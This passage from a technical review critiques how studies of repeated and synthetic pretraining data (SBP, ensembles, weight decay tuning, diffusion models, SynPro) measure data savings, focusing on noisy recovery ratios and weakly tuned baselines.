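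SBP beat the baseline on all nine tests in all three experiments, which is strong evidence that it helps. It is far less clear how much of the gap to the model with more unique data it closes. In the first experiment, it closed between 34% and 71% of the gap, depending on the test. With 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, one could report 14% or 160% from the same two models.

### What a small gap does to the ratio

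SciQ has 1,000 test questions. In the second experiment, the SBP model answered eight more of them correctly than the baseline did, and the oracle answered five more, so the 160% is eight divided by five. If the oracle had missed three more questions, the ratio would have been 400%, and if it had missed six more, the ratio would have been negative. The 453% on ARC-Challenge also comes from dividing by a small oracle gain. Out of 1,172 questions, the SBP model answered nine more correctly than the baseline did, and the oracle answered two more.

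Scores on such tests easily vary by this much. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Challenge varied by up to 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of its training. SBP's gains on that test were at most 1.62 points.

The two models that Yang and colleagues trained to justify their oracle are further evidence of the noise. The team calls their results nearly identical, and average accuracy was 53.57% for the model trained on repeated text and 53.65% for the one trained on fresh text. But the fresh-text model scored 3.2 points higher on ARC-Challenge and 5.2 points lower on WebQS. Without WebQS, it would have led by 1.1 points on average, so the close agreement in accuracy is partly luck. On SciQ, the repeated-text model scored 0.5 points higher, which equals the oracle's lead on SciQ in the second experiment.

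A short calculation shows how noise in the scores carries over to the ratio. Let G be the oracle's lead, r the recovery ratio and σ the standard deviation of each score if one repeated the training. If σ is much smaller than G and the errors are independent, then

error in r ≈ (σ/G) · √(1 + r² + (1 − r)²)

The square root lies between 1.2 and 1.4 for ratios between 0 and 1, so the lead must be at least 12 times the noise to measure the ratio to within about 10 percentage points.

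When the lead is close to the noise, the formula fails because the true lead might be zero. *Ratios* (2007) recommends Fieller's theorem for such cases. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explains that the resulting confidence region can be two separate unbounded intervals, or include every number, instead of being an ordinary interval. If σ is only 0.3 points, or three questions, the region for the SciQ result includes every number, so the 160% is compatible with any recovery ratio, including a negative one.

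The 17% figure for web text is less sensitive to measurement error. An error of 0.01 in each perplexity would move it by about 11 percentage points, so the true figure might be as low as 6% or as high as 28%, but it is very unlikely to be 160%.

Averaging over tests reduces the noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last tenth of their training data. Scores on single tasks differed by up to 1.7 points, but the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1. With that σ, the error in the 49% figure would be about 7 points. Runs that differ from the beginning probably vary more. If we treat all the differences between the two nearly identical models as noise, σ for the six-test average is about 0.8 points and the error in the 49% figure is over 50 points. This overestimates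 the error, since some of those differences must be real.

The 42% from the first experiment is much better supported because the oracle's lead there was three times as large. Under the same two assumptions, its error is between 2 and 18 points. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) recommends calling one dataset better than another only if the gain exceeds the variation between random seeds. A recovery ratio requires more, because both the method's gain and the oracle's lead must be much larger than the noise.

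### Why web text and exam questions disagree

Noise doesn't explain all the differences between the ratios. In both trillion-token experiments, the ratios for OpenWebText2 and LAMBADA were between 14% and 29%, well below those for average accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that perplexity had levelled off for the 3-billion-parameter model. But the oracle still lowered LAMBADA perplexity from 4.33 to 4.11, so improvement was possible, though SBP achieved little of it.

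Perplexity on web text reflects every token, including the names, phrasing and formatting of real pages. A model can learn these from synthetic pages only as well as the writer imitates them. A multiple-choice question counts as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, even slightly. Training on text about the same subject in several genres might strengthen the associations that decide such questions while doing little to improve predictions of ordinary pages. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

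The MMLU results fit this explanation. The team scored MMLU by perplexity because weak models' accuracy on it is erratic. Even with this measure, the recovery ratio was higher for MMLU than for web text in all three experiments, so the disagreement depends at least partly on the subject of the text, not only on the scoring method.

The best mixture can also depend on which of the two kinds of test is used. In the first experiment, the team tried 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion synthetic tokens. Perplexity on OpenWebText2 and LAMBADA fell with every increase, but most question-answering scores peaked at around 75 billion, the amount the team then used for the main result. Choosing the mixture on the same tests used to report results tends to overstate the method's benefit, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. The oracle's score was not selected in this way.

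Zitong Yang's thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), does not clearly separate accuracy from perplexity. It describes SBP as improving perplexity and closing up to 60% of the gap to the oracle, and argues that the gain is general because perplexity correlates with all later tasks. But the 60% refers to the larger model's accuracy, and that model closed 29% of the gap in web-text perplexity.

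### What the average supports

Yang and colleagues calculate the average recovery ratio by averaging the gains and then dividing, which gives 42%, 49% and 58%. Averaging the six separate ratios instead would give 44%, 73% and 121%, because a test with a tiny gap, such as SciQ or ARC-Challenge, can then dominate the result. Their method is better, but it weights each test in proportion to the oracle's lead on it. WebQS and TriviaQA together have 55% of the weight in the first experiment, while ARC-Challenge and Winogrande have 65% in the second, so the averages for different experiments measure rather different abilities.

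The claim that SBP works better with larger models is based on the ratio's rise from 49% to 58%. Almost half of the 6-billion-parameter model's total gain came from WebQS, the test on which the two nearly identical models differed by 5 points. Without WebQS, the ratio rises only from 45% to 49%.

On average across these tests, and at these budgets, SBP brought roughly half the accuracy gain of 10 to 20 times more unique text. This does not show that the synthetic text was worth half as much as fresh text. Scores rise more slowly as data grows, so half the gain in score usually takes much less than half of the extra unique tokens.

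### From one oracle to a curve

Converting the result into tokens requires a reference curve, and the study provides two points on one. With 3 billion parameters, a single pass over 200 billion tokens gave a perplexity of 4.72 on OpenWebText2, and a single pass over 400 billion gave 4.54. Interpolating between these points, two passes over 200 billion tokens were equivalent to about 385 billion new tokens, so a repeated token was worth about 0.9 of a new one. If the same holds for the oracle in the second experiment, its two passes over 482 billion tokens were equivalent to about 950 billion new tokens, which gives a third point at a perplexity of 4.39.

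On this rough curve, the baseline in the second experiment was already worth about 475 billion unique tokens, although it had only 50 billion. SBP raised that by about 55 billion, to 530 billion. Matching the oracle would have taken another 475 billion over the baseline, so SBP closed about 12% of the gap in tokens, compared with a recovery ratio of 17% in perplexity. The recovery ratio alone does not show how much repetition had achieved without SBP.

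Even with the curve, the result depends on the test. On LAMBADA, the same method gives a gain of about 40 billion tokens. On MMLU, the baseline was equivalent to about 400 billion tokens, and the SBP model exceeded the oracle, so its value lies beyond the end of the curve.

More points would also reveal noise that can't be seen with a single oracle. Going from 200 to 400 billion fresh tokens raised average accuracy by only 0.45 points, and WebQS fell from 19.4% to 13.6%. Fresh text is unlikely to have made the model that much worse, so at least one of the two WebQS scores must be unrepresentative. A smooth curve through many runs depends less on any one of them, and Heineman and colleagues found that averaging over several checkpoints of the same run also makes comparisons more reliable.

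Yang and colleagues give two reasons for not fitting a full scaling law to SBP. Very small models may not write coherent text, and every new corpus size requires finding the pairs, training the writer and generating billions of tokens again. Neither reason applies to a reference curve, which needs only ordinary training on fresh text. Their 200-billion-token runs took about 11,000 hours of processor time each, so single passes over 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens would have taken less than 10,000 hours in total. Those runs would have shown how many fresh tokens the baseline and SBP were each worth in the first experiment, where the gaps are large enough to measure well. Yu and Xiong come closer to such a curve in their study of SynPro, which has oracles at several budgets from 13.1 to 69.9 billion tokens.

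## How far does the answer depend on how well the baseline was trained?

The oracle, the repetition baseline and every point on a reference curve are training runs, so their results depend on the settings chosen for them. A method can look good only because its competitor was trained with poor settings. Chai and Xiong show how easily this happens. They trained a model with 59 million parameters using two optimizers, AdamW (the usual choice) and Muon (a newer one). An optimizer is the rule that turns the calculated corrections into changes to the parameters. Every run processed 3.2 billion tokens, so runs with more epochs used less unique text. Losses are in bits per byte, and the extra loss is the increase over the same optimizer's run on fresh text.

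| Epochs, R | Unique tokens, U | Loss with Muon | Loss with AdamW | Extra loss, Muon | Extra loss, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 billion | 1.113 | 1.153 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.8 billion | 1.124 | 1.158 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.4 billion | 1.161 | 1.189 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| 16 | 0.2 billion | 1.280 | 1.283 | 0.167 | 0.131 |
| 32 | 0.1 billion | 1.868 | 1.761 | 0.755 | 0.608 |

Muon is better by 0.040 on fresh text but worse by 0.107 after 32 epochs. A team that picks its optimizer using single-pass runs can therefore pick the wrong one for heavy repetition. The comparisons use single runs without weight decay, but both differences are far above the resolution limit of 0.002.

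A researcher who trains with Muon can be misled by a baseline copied from an older study that used AdamW. Four passes over 0.8 billion tokens with Muon gave a loss of 1.124, while one pass over 3.2 billion fresh tokens with AdamW gave 1.153. This comparison would make repeated tokens seem worth more than fresh ones, although repetition raised Muon's loss by 0.011. The extra loss from repetition can mislead in the other direction. It is smaller for AdamW at every epoch count, but Muon still reaches a clearly lower loss up to eight epochs.

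### A tuned recipe for 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Their baseline, which they call the standard recipe, repeats the text and enlarges the model. They tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for four model sizes from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept weight decay, the setting that pulls parameters towards zero, at its usual value of 0.1.

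Results with this recipe soon stopped improving. With too many epochs, the loss on the training text kept falling while the held-out loss rose. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

The team then tuned weight decay together with the other two settings. Starting from a guess, they changed one setting at a time, retrained, and stopped when no neighbouring value gave a better model. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. The best number of epochs doubled at every size, and each larger model now beat the smaller ones.

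Kim and colleagues had to repeat this search for every model size. When they used the smallest model's weight decay for all the others, the larger models were no longer reliably better. Someone who had tuned only the smallest model could have concluded that 200 million tokens are too few for a large model.

A power law describes the four tuned losses, with N in billions:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The constant 3.43 is the asymptote, the loss the law predicts for an infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by their asymptotes because comparing them at a fixed compute budget makes little sense when compute is unlimited.

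Kim and colleagues found a lower asymptote with ensembles. An ensemble averages the outputs of K separately trained models. With members of 300 million parameters, trained with the best settings for a single model, the predicted loss falls towards 3.34 as K grows. An ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay made it worse on its own but lowered the ensemble's asymptote to 3.27. They suggest that members which overfit more may learn more varied things from the text. When both the number of members and their size grow without limit, the predicted loss is 3.17.

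The gains also appeared on benchmarks that the team ran only after choosing its recipes. On three question-answering tests, the best ensemble was about 9% better on average than the best model from the standard recipe.

### How a loss of 3.17 becomes a factor of 5.17

To express these losses as amounts of data, Kim and colleagues also trained the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion unique tokens, tuning it each time. They then fitted a curve E + B/U^β, where U is the number of unique tokens, to the best losses at these three sizes and at 200 million. A floor E of 1.93 and an exponent β of 0.233 reproduce their published multipliers. On this curve, a loss of 3.17 corresponds to about 1.03 billion tokens, or 5.17 times 200 million. The figures marked "about" in the table come from the same curve.

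| Recipe, with 200 million unique tokens | Trained or extrapolated | Loss | Multiplier over the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trained | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | about 3.46 | 2.09 |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | Extrapolated | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models, single-model settings | Extrapolated | 3.34 | about 3.0 |
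| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models, ensemble settings | Extrapolated | 3.27 | about 3.7 |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | about 3.27 | 3.75 |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | Extrapolated | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Every point on the curve is the best repeated run at a weight decay of 0.1, so the 5.17 is a multiplier relative to partly tuned repetition. It is not the ratio of equivalent unique data to unique data as this reference has used it so far. The equivalent data would be larger if measured against a curve of single passes, which reach higher losses on the same text.

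Tuning weight decay alone gives a factor of 2.29, which is about half of the total 5.17-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale. With the tuned single model as the baseline, ensembles would have brought a factor of about 5.17/2.29, or 2.3, assuming that the two curves are parallel, as their fitted exponents suggest. A developer who has already tuned weight decay can therefore expect a factor of about 2.3 from adopting the rest, compared with 5.17 for one who still uses a weight decay of 0.1.

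A small improvement in the baseline makes a large difference because the conversion from loss to data raises the ratio of the losses to a high power. With L_b for the baseline's loss and L_m for the method's,

multiplier = ((L_b − E)/(L_m − E))^(1/β)

Here 1/β is about 4.3. If better tuning lowered the baseline's loss from 3.75 to 3.70, and lowered the rest of its curve in proportion, the multiplier would fall from 5.17 to about 4.6.

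The standard recipe could probably be improved by that much. Because of a default setting that Kim and colleagues noticed late, their model with 1.4 billion parameters had only 16 layers, while the one with 600 million had 24. This may have contributed to the larger model's poor result. They also kept the text in the same order in every epoch. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports large effects from batch size, the amount of text used for each update, in the same kind of experiment. It also reports gains from repacking the text into new sequences in every epoch and from using one set of embeddings for both input and output. These changes could improve the ensembles as well as the baseline, so it isn't clear whether the multiplier would rise or fall.

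An ensemble also takes more compute to run. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble uses 7 billion parameters for every token, compared with 600 million in the best standard model. They avoided most of the extra inference compute by training a single 300-million-parameter model on the real text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size. This model reached a loss of 3.36, which keeps 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size and corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 on the curve above.

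### How reliable is an asymptote?

The power law behind the 3.43 has three constants fitted to only four points, so a good fit is weak evidence that the law is right. Kim and colleagues found that the estimated asymptotes moved by at most 0.02 across three random seeds. A shift of 0.02 on the data curve changes the multiplier of 2.29 by about 6%. The extrapolation is also short, since the largest model trained was already within about 0.03 of the asymptote.

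The 3.17 is much less certain. To get it, the team fitted one power law for each model size to ensembles of up to five members, then fitted another through the four asymptotes. The result lies about 0.10 below the best ensemble they trained, and extrapolating beyond that ensemble raises the multiplier from 3.75 to 5.17. An error of up to 0.05 in either direction in the asymptote would put the multiplier between 4.4 and 6.2. The 3.75 is safer to quote because it requires no such extrapolation.

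Reading the data off the curve adds little further uncertainty at 200 million tokens, because 1.03 billion lies between two measured points. It adds more for the larger corpora, because five times 400 million tokens is 2 billion, and the measured curve ends at 1.6 billion. The claim that the saving persists at larger scales therefore depends on the fitted exponents being similar.

Different seeds test the noise in the runs but not the shape of the formula. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, tuning weight decay, learning rate and epochs for every combination. In the Chinchilla law, halving the data costs a small model as much as a large one. In their runs, the cost grew with model size. They propose a formula in which the two shortages interact:

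L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply the limit shifts from model size to data. The form with ρ had a typical error of 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla form with the same number of constants. On the runs of Kim and colleagues, the errors were 0.008 and 0.040, respectively.

Yet the better formula also gives an implausible limit. For an infinitely large model, Xu and colleagues obtain a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, with U in billions. A floor of 0.306 would mean that a model trained on unlimited text could predict web pages as if choosing among only 1.4 equally likely tokens. The curves of Kim and colleagues have floors of about 1.9. Xu and colleagues' formula can still be useful for comparing 200 million with 300 million tokens, since that uses only a short stretch of the curve, but its accuracy there is little evidence of what the loss would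 be with unlimited data.

### Why the factor for mathematics is a different kind of number

Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold data saving on mathematical text. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics, taken from a corpus of 73 billion. They then measured average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Mathematical tokens | Average accuracy |
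|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Reference settings | 4 billion | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches, repeated epochs | 4 billion | 35.8% |
| The same, ensemble of 4 | 4 billion | 40.4% |
| The same, ensemble of 8 | 4 billion | 40.6% |
| Reference settings | 73 billion | 39.2% |

The factor of 17.5 is roughly the ratio of the two corpus sizes and isn't calculated from a curve. Ensembles of four and eight models both beat the model trained on the full corpus, so both get the same factor. It would still have been 17.5 if the reference recipe had stopped improving after 30 billion tokens.

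The baseline's settings matter here too. Smaller batches alone, without repetition or new text, closed 45% of the gap between the two runs with reference settings. They might also have raised the score of the run on 73 billion tokens, which trailed the ensemble by only 1.4 points.

The count covers only the mathematical text, which is a small part of the model's training data. The result is useful to someone adapting a trained model to a specialty, but it is not evidence that a developer training from scratch would need only a seventeenth of the text.

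### Weight decay changes the yardstick as well

The best weight decay for one pass over fresh text differs from the best one for many passes. Lovelace and colleagues, whose law adds a separate penalty for overfitting, trained a similar range of models at each of four values of weight decay and fitted their law to each set. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P from 0.023 to 0.007, a drop of about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cut P to 0.0008. Switching to a more strictly filtered educational corpus changed P by only 5%.

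Stronger weight decay made single-pass training worse at every compute budget. The fitted floor E rose from 1.84 at a weight decay of 0.1 to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. The best setting therefore depends on how much text and compute a developer has. With 100 million unique tokens, the fitted laws predict that a weight decay of 1.0 becomes better than 0.5 at about 1.1 × 10^18 operations. With 400 million, they predict that this happens at about 13 times as many operations.

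The team tested such predictions by training models with the size and number of epochs that the law predicts to be best for each setting. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, strong weight decay gave a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for standard weight decay. Near the predicted crossover, the two settings performed about equally well.

These results also affect the older discount law. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted it to their runs, R*, the constant that sets how much repetition can add, was 7.75 with standard weight decay and 13.97 with strong weight decay. Each fit uses its own single-pass curve, and the curve for strong weight decay is worse. A run measured against a worse curve gets more equivalent data for the same loss, so the higher R* does not show that strong weight decay nearly doubles what repeated text can contribute.

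The published constants of the longer penalty law show the size of this effect. The table gives the law's predictions for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Epochs, R | Loss | U_eq on the curve for the same weight decay | U_eq on the curve for weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 3.21 | 0.98 billion | 0.98 billion |
| 1.0 | 8 | 3.20 | 1.32 billion | 1.01 billion |
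| 0.1 | 16 | 3.41 | 0.55 billion | 0.55 billion |
| 1.0 | 16 | 3.18 | 1.47 billion | 1.09 billion |

At eight epochs, the two models are almost equally good, but strong weight decay appears to add a third to the equivalent data. Nearly all of that apparent gain comes from measuring against a worse baseline. At 16 epochs, strong weight decay doubles the equivalent data even on the common curve, though measuring the model against its own curve still overstates the gain.

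Using the same curve from the best single-pass recipe for every comparison avoids the problem, provided that the repeated runs are also tuned. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed throughout, but Kim and colleagues found that stronger weight decay works best with a higher learning rate. Some of the loss that strong weight decay adds in a single pass may therefore come from an unsuitable learning rate.

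Tuning can also change which corpus looks better. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares repeating strictly filtered web text with training on a larger, more loosely filtered corpus that contains it. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, repeating the smaller corpus gave significantly better results across 22 tasks once weight decay was matched to the number of repeats. The two corpora differ in quality as well as size, so the comparison doesn't measure how much each repeated token is worth, but it does show that weight decay also matters in larger models.

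Whether more compute eventually becomes useless on a fixed corpus also depends on these settings. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) extend the penalty law with a term for ensembles and increase weight decay as models grow. With both changes, loss keeps falling as compute increases, while earlier recipes get worse. Their rule for choosing the settings remained close to optimal at 16 times the compute used to fit it. They extrapolate much further when they recommend, for 5 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's ratio would give.

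### Do diffusion models learn more from repeated text?

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead receives a text with a random share of its tokens hidden and predicts the hidden ones. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a somewhat new prediction task each time a text is repeated. In 2025, Prabhudesai and colleagues and, separately, Ni and colleagues reported that diffusion models beat autoregressive ones when both train repeatedly on limited data. They attributed the advantage to this variety and to learning to predict tokens in any order.

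Xu and colleagues object that both studies used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which is far too low for an autoregressive model on repeated text. They repeated the comparison with 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With the original weight decay, the diffusion model outperformed the autoregressive model by 0.28, as the earlier studies had found. Better tuning then improved the autoregressive model by 0.46 and removed the gap. The two kinds of model were also about equal at 140 and 664 million parameters. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which stronger regularisation was enough to make autoregressive training competitive in a model with 600 million parameters.

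This is a good reason to doubt that the published gap came mainly from diffusion itself, but it doesn't show that autoregressive models are better. The diffusion loss is an upper bound on the model's true prediction error, so a diffusion loss of 3.60 clearly beats an autoregressive loss of 3.88, but a diffusion loss of 3.48 may or may not be worse than an autoregressive loss of 3.42. Xu and colleagues also tuned the two models unevenly. They searched for the best number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for the autoregressive model, then gave the diffusion model the same weight decay and kept Prabhudesai and colleagues' values for its other settings. But they favored diffusion in another way, by counting its lowest loss at any epoch and only the autoregressive model's final loss.

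Equal losses on the same text also don't show how much compute each model used. Diffusion training hides half the tokens on average, and the model learns only from predicting those, so each pass gives it about half as many predictions.

To test whether hiding tokens helps a model that is already well regularised, Xu and colleagues added it to autoregressive training. The model learns to predict the next token both from the intact text and from a copy with random tokens hidden, which takes two passes per batch instead of one. Over five seeds, the loss fell by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Hiding tokens helps, but only by about a tenth of the gap in the original comparison.

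They put its value at 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique data for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. That estimate is for infinitely large models, and on their curve it corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.08 to 0.10. The difference of 0.03 that they measured with 100 million tokens corresponds to only about 8% more data on the same curve. They also fitted a separate power law at each corpus size for the masked models but used the interacting law for the baseline, so some of the difference between the two may come from the fits.

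The largest benchmark gain, 10 points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the baseline scored only 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Fifty-six times as much data, compared with what?

The largest recent multipliers come from data other than text. In the Q Labs study *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) applied one recipe for repeated data to DNA sequences, descriptions of crystals, and molecules written as strings of characters. They report that a baseline would need up to 56 times as much unique data to match their models on molecules, and up to 24 times as much on DNA and on crystals.

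Each figure has a different baseline. For molecules, it is the recipe of an earlier project called MLM-Scaling. For DNA, it is a scaled-down version of Evo 2, a large genome model, and for crystals it is CrystaLLM. The figure for molecules may be higher than the one for DNA (56 versus 24) because the molecule recipe left more room for improvement, not because molecules benefit more from repetition.

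The new recipe divides training into 64 cycles. Within each cycle, the learning rate falls and weight decay rises, and the program saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot, at the end. Each cycle also trains the model to match the previous snapshot's predictions. The program makes predictions by averaging the probabilities from all 64 snapshots, so a single training run produces an ensemble.

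The models also reuse their layers. The molecular model has 12 blocks of layers but applies ten of them three times, for 32 block applications per token. With 64 snapshots, that makes 2,048 applications per prediction, about 170 times as many as a single pass through one 12-block model. The multipliers measure only unique data, so they don't include this extra computation.

For one molecular run with 20 million unique tokens, Satheesh and colleagues also compare the recipe with tuned repetition. Tuned repetition reached a loss of 0.6095, single snapshots levelled off at about 0.600, and the average of all 64 snapshots reached 0.5935. The whole recipe improved on tuned repetition by 0.016. A single snapshot achieved about 60% of that improvement, and averaging added the other 40%.

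A multiplier over the original recipe includes any gain from tuned repetition alone. Placing the loss of tuned repetition on the same baseline curve would separate that gain from the effect of the other methods. If tuned repetition were worth 20 times the data, for example, a total of 56 would leave a factor of 2.8 for the snapshots, the reused layers and the rest. Without that curve, the difference of 0.016 cannot be converted into tokens.

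Satheesh and colleagues also beat NovoMolGen, a molecular model trained on about 350 times as much data, on all eight tasks of a standard benchmark after fine-tuning. They matched HybriDNA on DNA tasks with about 1/800 of its data. These are strong results for small corpora, but the ratios compare corpus sizes, as does the 17.5 for mathematics. They do not show how little data NovoMolGen and HybriDNA could have needed if their developers had tuned them for training on repeated data.

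## Why can synthetic text look better or worse than it is?

Repeated text differs from fresh text only in that the model being trained has seen it before, but synthetic text can differ in several ways. The model that writes it, called the generator, may add facts from its own training, drop the clutter of the original web page, or turn the content into something like a test question. Each of these changes can raise the trained model's scores even if it has learned nothing more from the original corpus. A change of style can also make synthetic text look worse when researchers judge a model by how well it predicts ordinary web pages. Tuning the baseline does not remove any of these effects.

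SynPro, which Yu and Xiong credit with 5.2 times the equivalent data of plain repetition, is a good case for separating them because the study gives results for every test and for versions of the method with one part removed.

### How SynPro writes its text

Yu and Xiong begin with a small random sample of DCLM-Baseline, which they call organic text. For their 400-million-parameter model, the main sample has 0.8 billion tokens, a tenth of the Chinchilla recommendation. Two generators then rewrite every document. Both start as OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The first rephrases the text, changing words and grammar but keeping the meaning. The second reformats it, for instance turning a passage about the Delphi method, a way of polling experts, into questions and answers about the method's origin and purpose.

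Reinforcement learning then improves the generators. Each writes eight versions of a document, and training makes the better-rewarded versions more likely. The reward includes a quality grade from a small model called DataMan, which scores the text on coherence and similar criteria. It also includes faithfulness. A rephrased document must stay close to the original in meaning, structure and length, and a judge model checks whether reformatted questions and answers agree with their source.

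The third part, influence, estimates how much a text would help the current model with FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. Measuring this directly would mean training on each text separately. But for a small training step of size s, training on a text x changes the FLAN loss by about −s(g_x · g_FLAN), where each g is a gradient, and training on FLAN changes the loss on x by the same amount. The team can therefore train once on FLAN and compare the losses on each text:

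influence of x = loss on x before training on FLAN − loss on x afterwards

A text scores well if a model can predict it more easily after learning FLAN's tasks. Influence counts three times as much as each of the other two parts of the score.

The model under study trains on the organic and synthetic text until an epoch fails to bring its FLAN loss lower than in both of the previous two epochs. SynPro then retrains the generators for this model, rewrites the whole corpus again, and adds the new text to the old. The process converged after three rounds. The oracle, called Unique, trains on as many tokens as SynPro, all of them fresh text from DCLM-Baseline.

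Token counts in the table are in billions. The last column shows the recovery ratio for HellaSwag alone, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short text.

| Model | Organic tokens | Tokens processed by SynPro and oracle | U_eq of repetition | U_eq of SynPro | Multiplier | Recovery ratio, nine tests | Recovery ratio, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 0.4 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 88% | 54% |
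| 400M | 0.8 | 48.0 | 6.6 | 34.1 | 5.2 | 79% | 45% |
| 400M | 1.2 | 61.2 | 7.9 | 67.6 | 8.6 | 111% | 72% |
| 1.1B | 2.2 | 56.8 | 15.5 | 57.4 | 3.7 | 106% | 49% |
| 2B | 4.0 | 69.9 | 21.8 | 73.9 | 3.4 | 124% | 42% |

SynPro clearly beats repetition in every setting, but the size of its lead depends on how well the team trained the baseline. The published training settings list no weight decay, and weight decay made a large difference to repetition in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Better-tuned repetition might have been worth more than 6.6 billion tokens.

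Using SynPro's synthetic text takes more compute than repeating the organic text. With the 400-million-parameter model, SynPro took 13.6 hours on an H100 processor per 0.8 billion organic tokens, compared with 2.7 for repetition. With the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it took 49.0 hours per 2.2 billion organic tokens, compared with 19.2. These figures assume that the model trains on each synthetic text once. In practice it trains on the text several times, so generating the text and training the generators took only 27% of the smaller model's total of 221 hours and 19% of the larger model's 614. Based on the token counts, the repetition runs took about 37 and 343 hours.

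### Does SynPro beat fresh text?

Yu and Xiong say that SynPro outperforms the oracle in the last three settings. Its lead in average accuracy is 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, about the size of the run-to-run noise estimated earlier for such averages. The pattern is clearer in the individual tests. Each number below is SynPro's lead over the oracle in percentage points.

| Test | 400M, 1.2B organic tokens | 1.1B | 2B |
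|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | +4.2 | +5.2 | +5.6 |
| SocialIQA | +0.8 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| SciQ | +0.7 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | +2.5 | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| OpenBookQA | −1.0 | −2.0 | +2.2 |
| WinoGrande | −0.5 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| PIQA | −1.3 | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| HellaSwag | −1.6 | −3.4 | −2.6 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Average without CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

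At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro beats the oracle on only four of the nine tests. One of them is CommonsenseQA, a set of short questions about everyday knowledge, where SynPro scores 0.459 and the oracle scores 0.406. Without that test, the oracle would have the higher average. On HellaSwag, the oracle scores 0.526 and SynPro scores 0.492. In the three tests that SynPro loses in every column, the model has to complete a text or choose a way to do something, rather than answer a factual question.

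Held-out loss would be a useful second measure, but the study reports it only for SynPro, repetition and RePro, the earlier rephrasing method, not for the oracle. SynPro lowered the loss relative to repetition by 0.084 on text from DCLM, 0.117 on C4 and 0.151 on the Pile, a mixed collection of books, papers, code and web pages. Training with SynPro therefore taught the model more than how to answer questions.

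The C4 constants of Muennighoff and colleagues give a rough estimate of how the oracle might have done. On their curve, increasing the fresh tokens from 15.5 to 56.8 billion lowers the loss by about 0.14. With that improvement, the oracle would beat SynPro on DCLM and C4 and match it on the Pile. The constants come from other models and another corpus, so the estimate can't replace the missing measurement, but it gives no reason to think that SynPro beats fresh text at predicting web pages.

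### Where do the 67.6 billion tokens come from?

With 1.2 billion organic tokens, SynPro processed 61.2 billion tokens, which were counted as equivalent to 67.6 billion unique tokens. This gives a token value η of 1.11, so a repeated or synthetic token would be worth more than a fresh one. Yu and Xiong do not say how they obtained this value.

SynPro's equivalent unique data is hard to reconstruct because the oracle's scores had almost stopped rising. The oracle's average accuracy was 48.35% at 13.1 billion tokens, 51.21% at 48.0 billion and 51.33% at 61.2 billion. SynPro reached 51.75%. With data on a logarithmic scale, a line through the oracle's scores at 48.0 and 61.2 billion tokens reaches SynPro's accuracy at about 143 billion. A line through its scores at 13.1 and 61.2 billion reaches that accuracy at about 76 billion.

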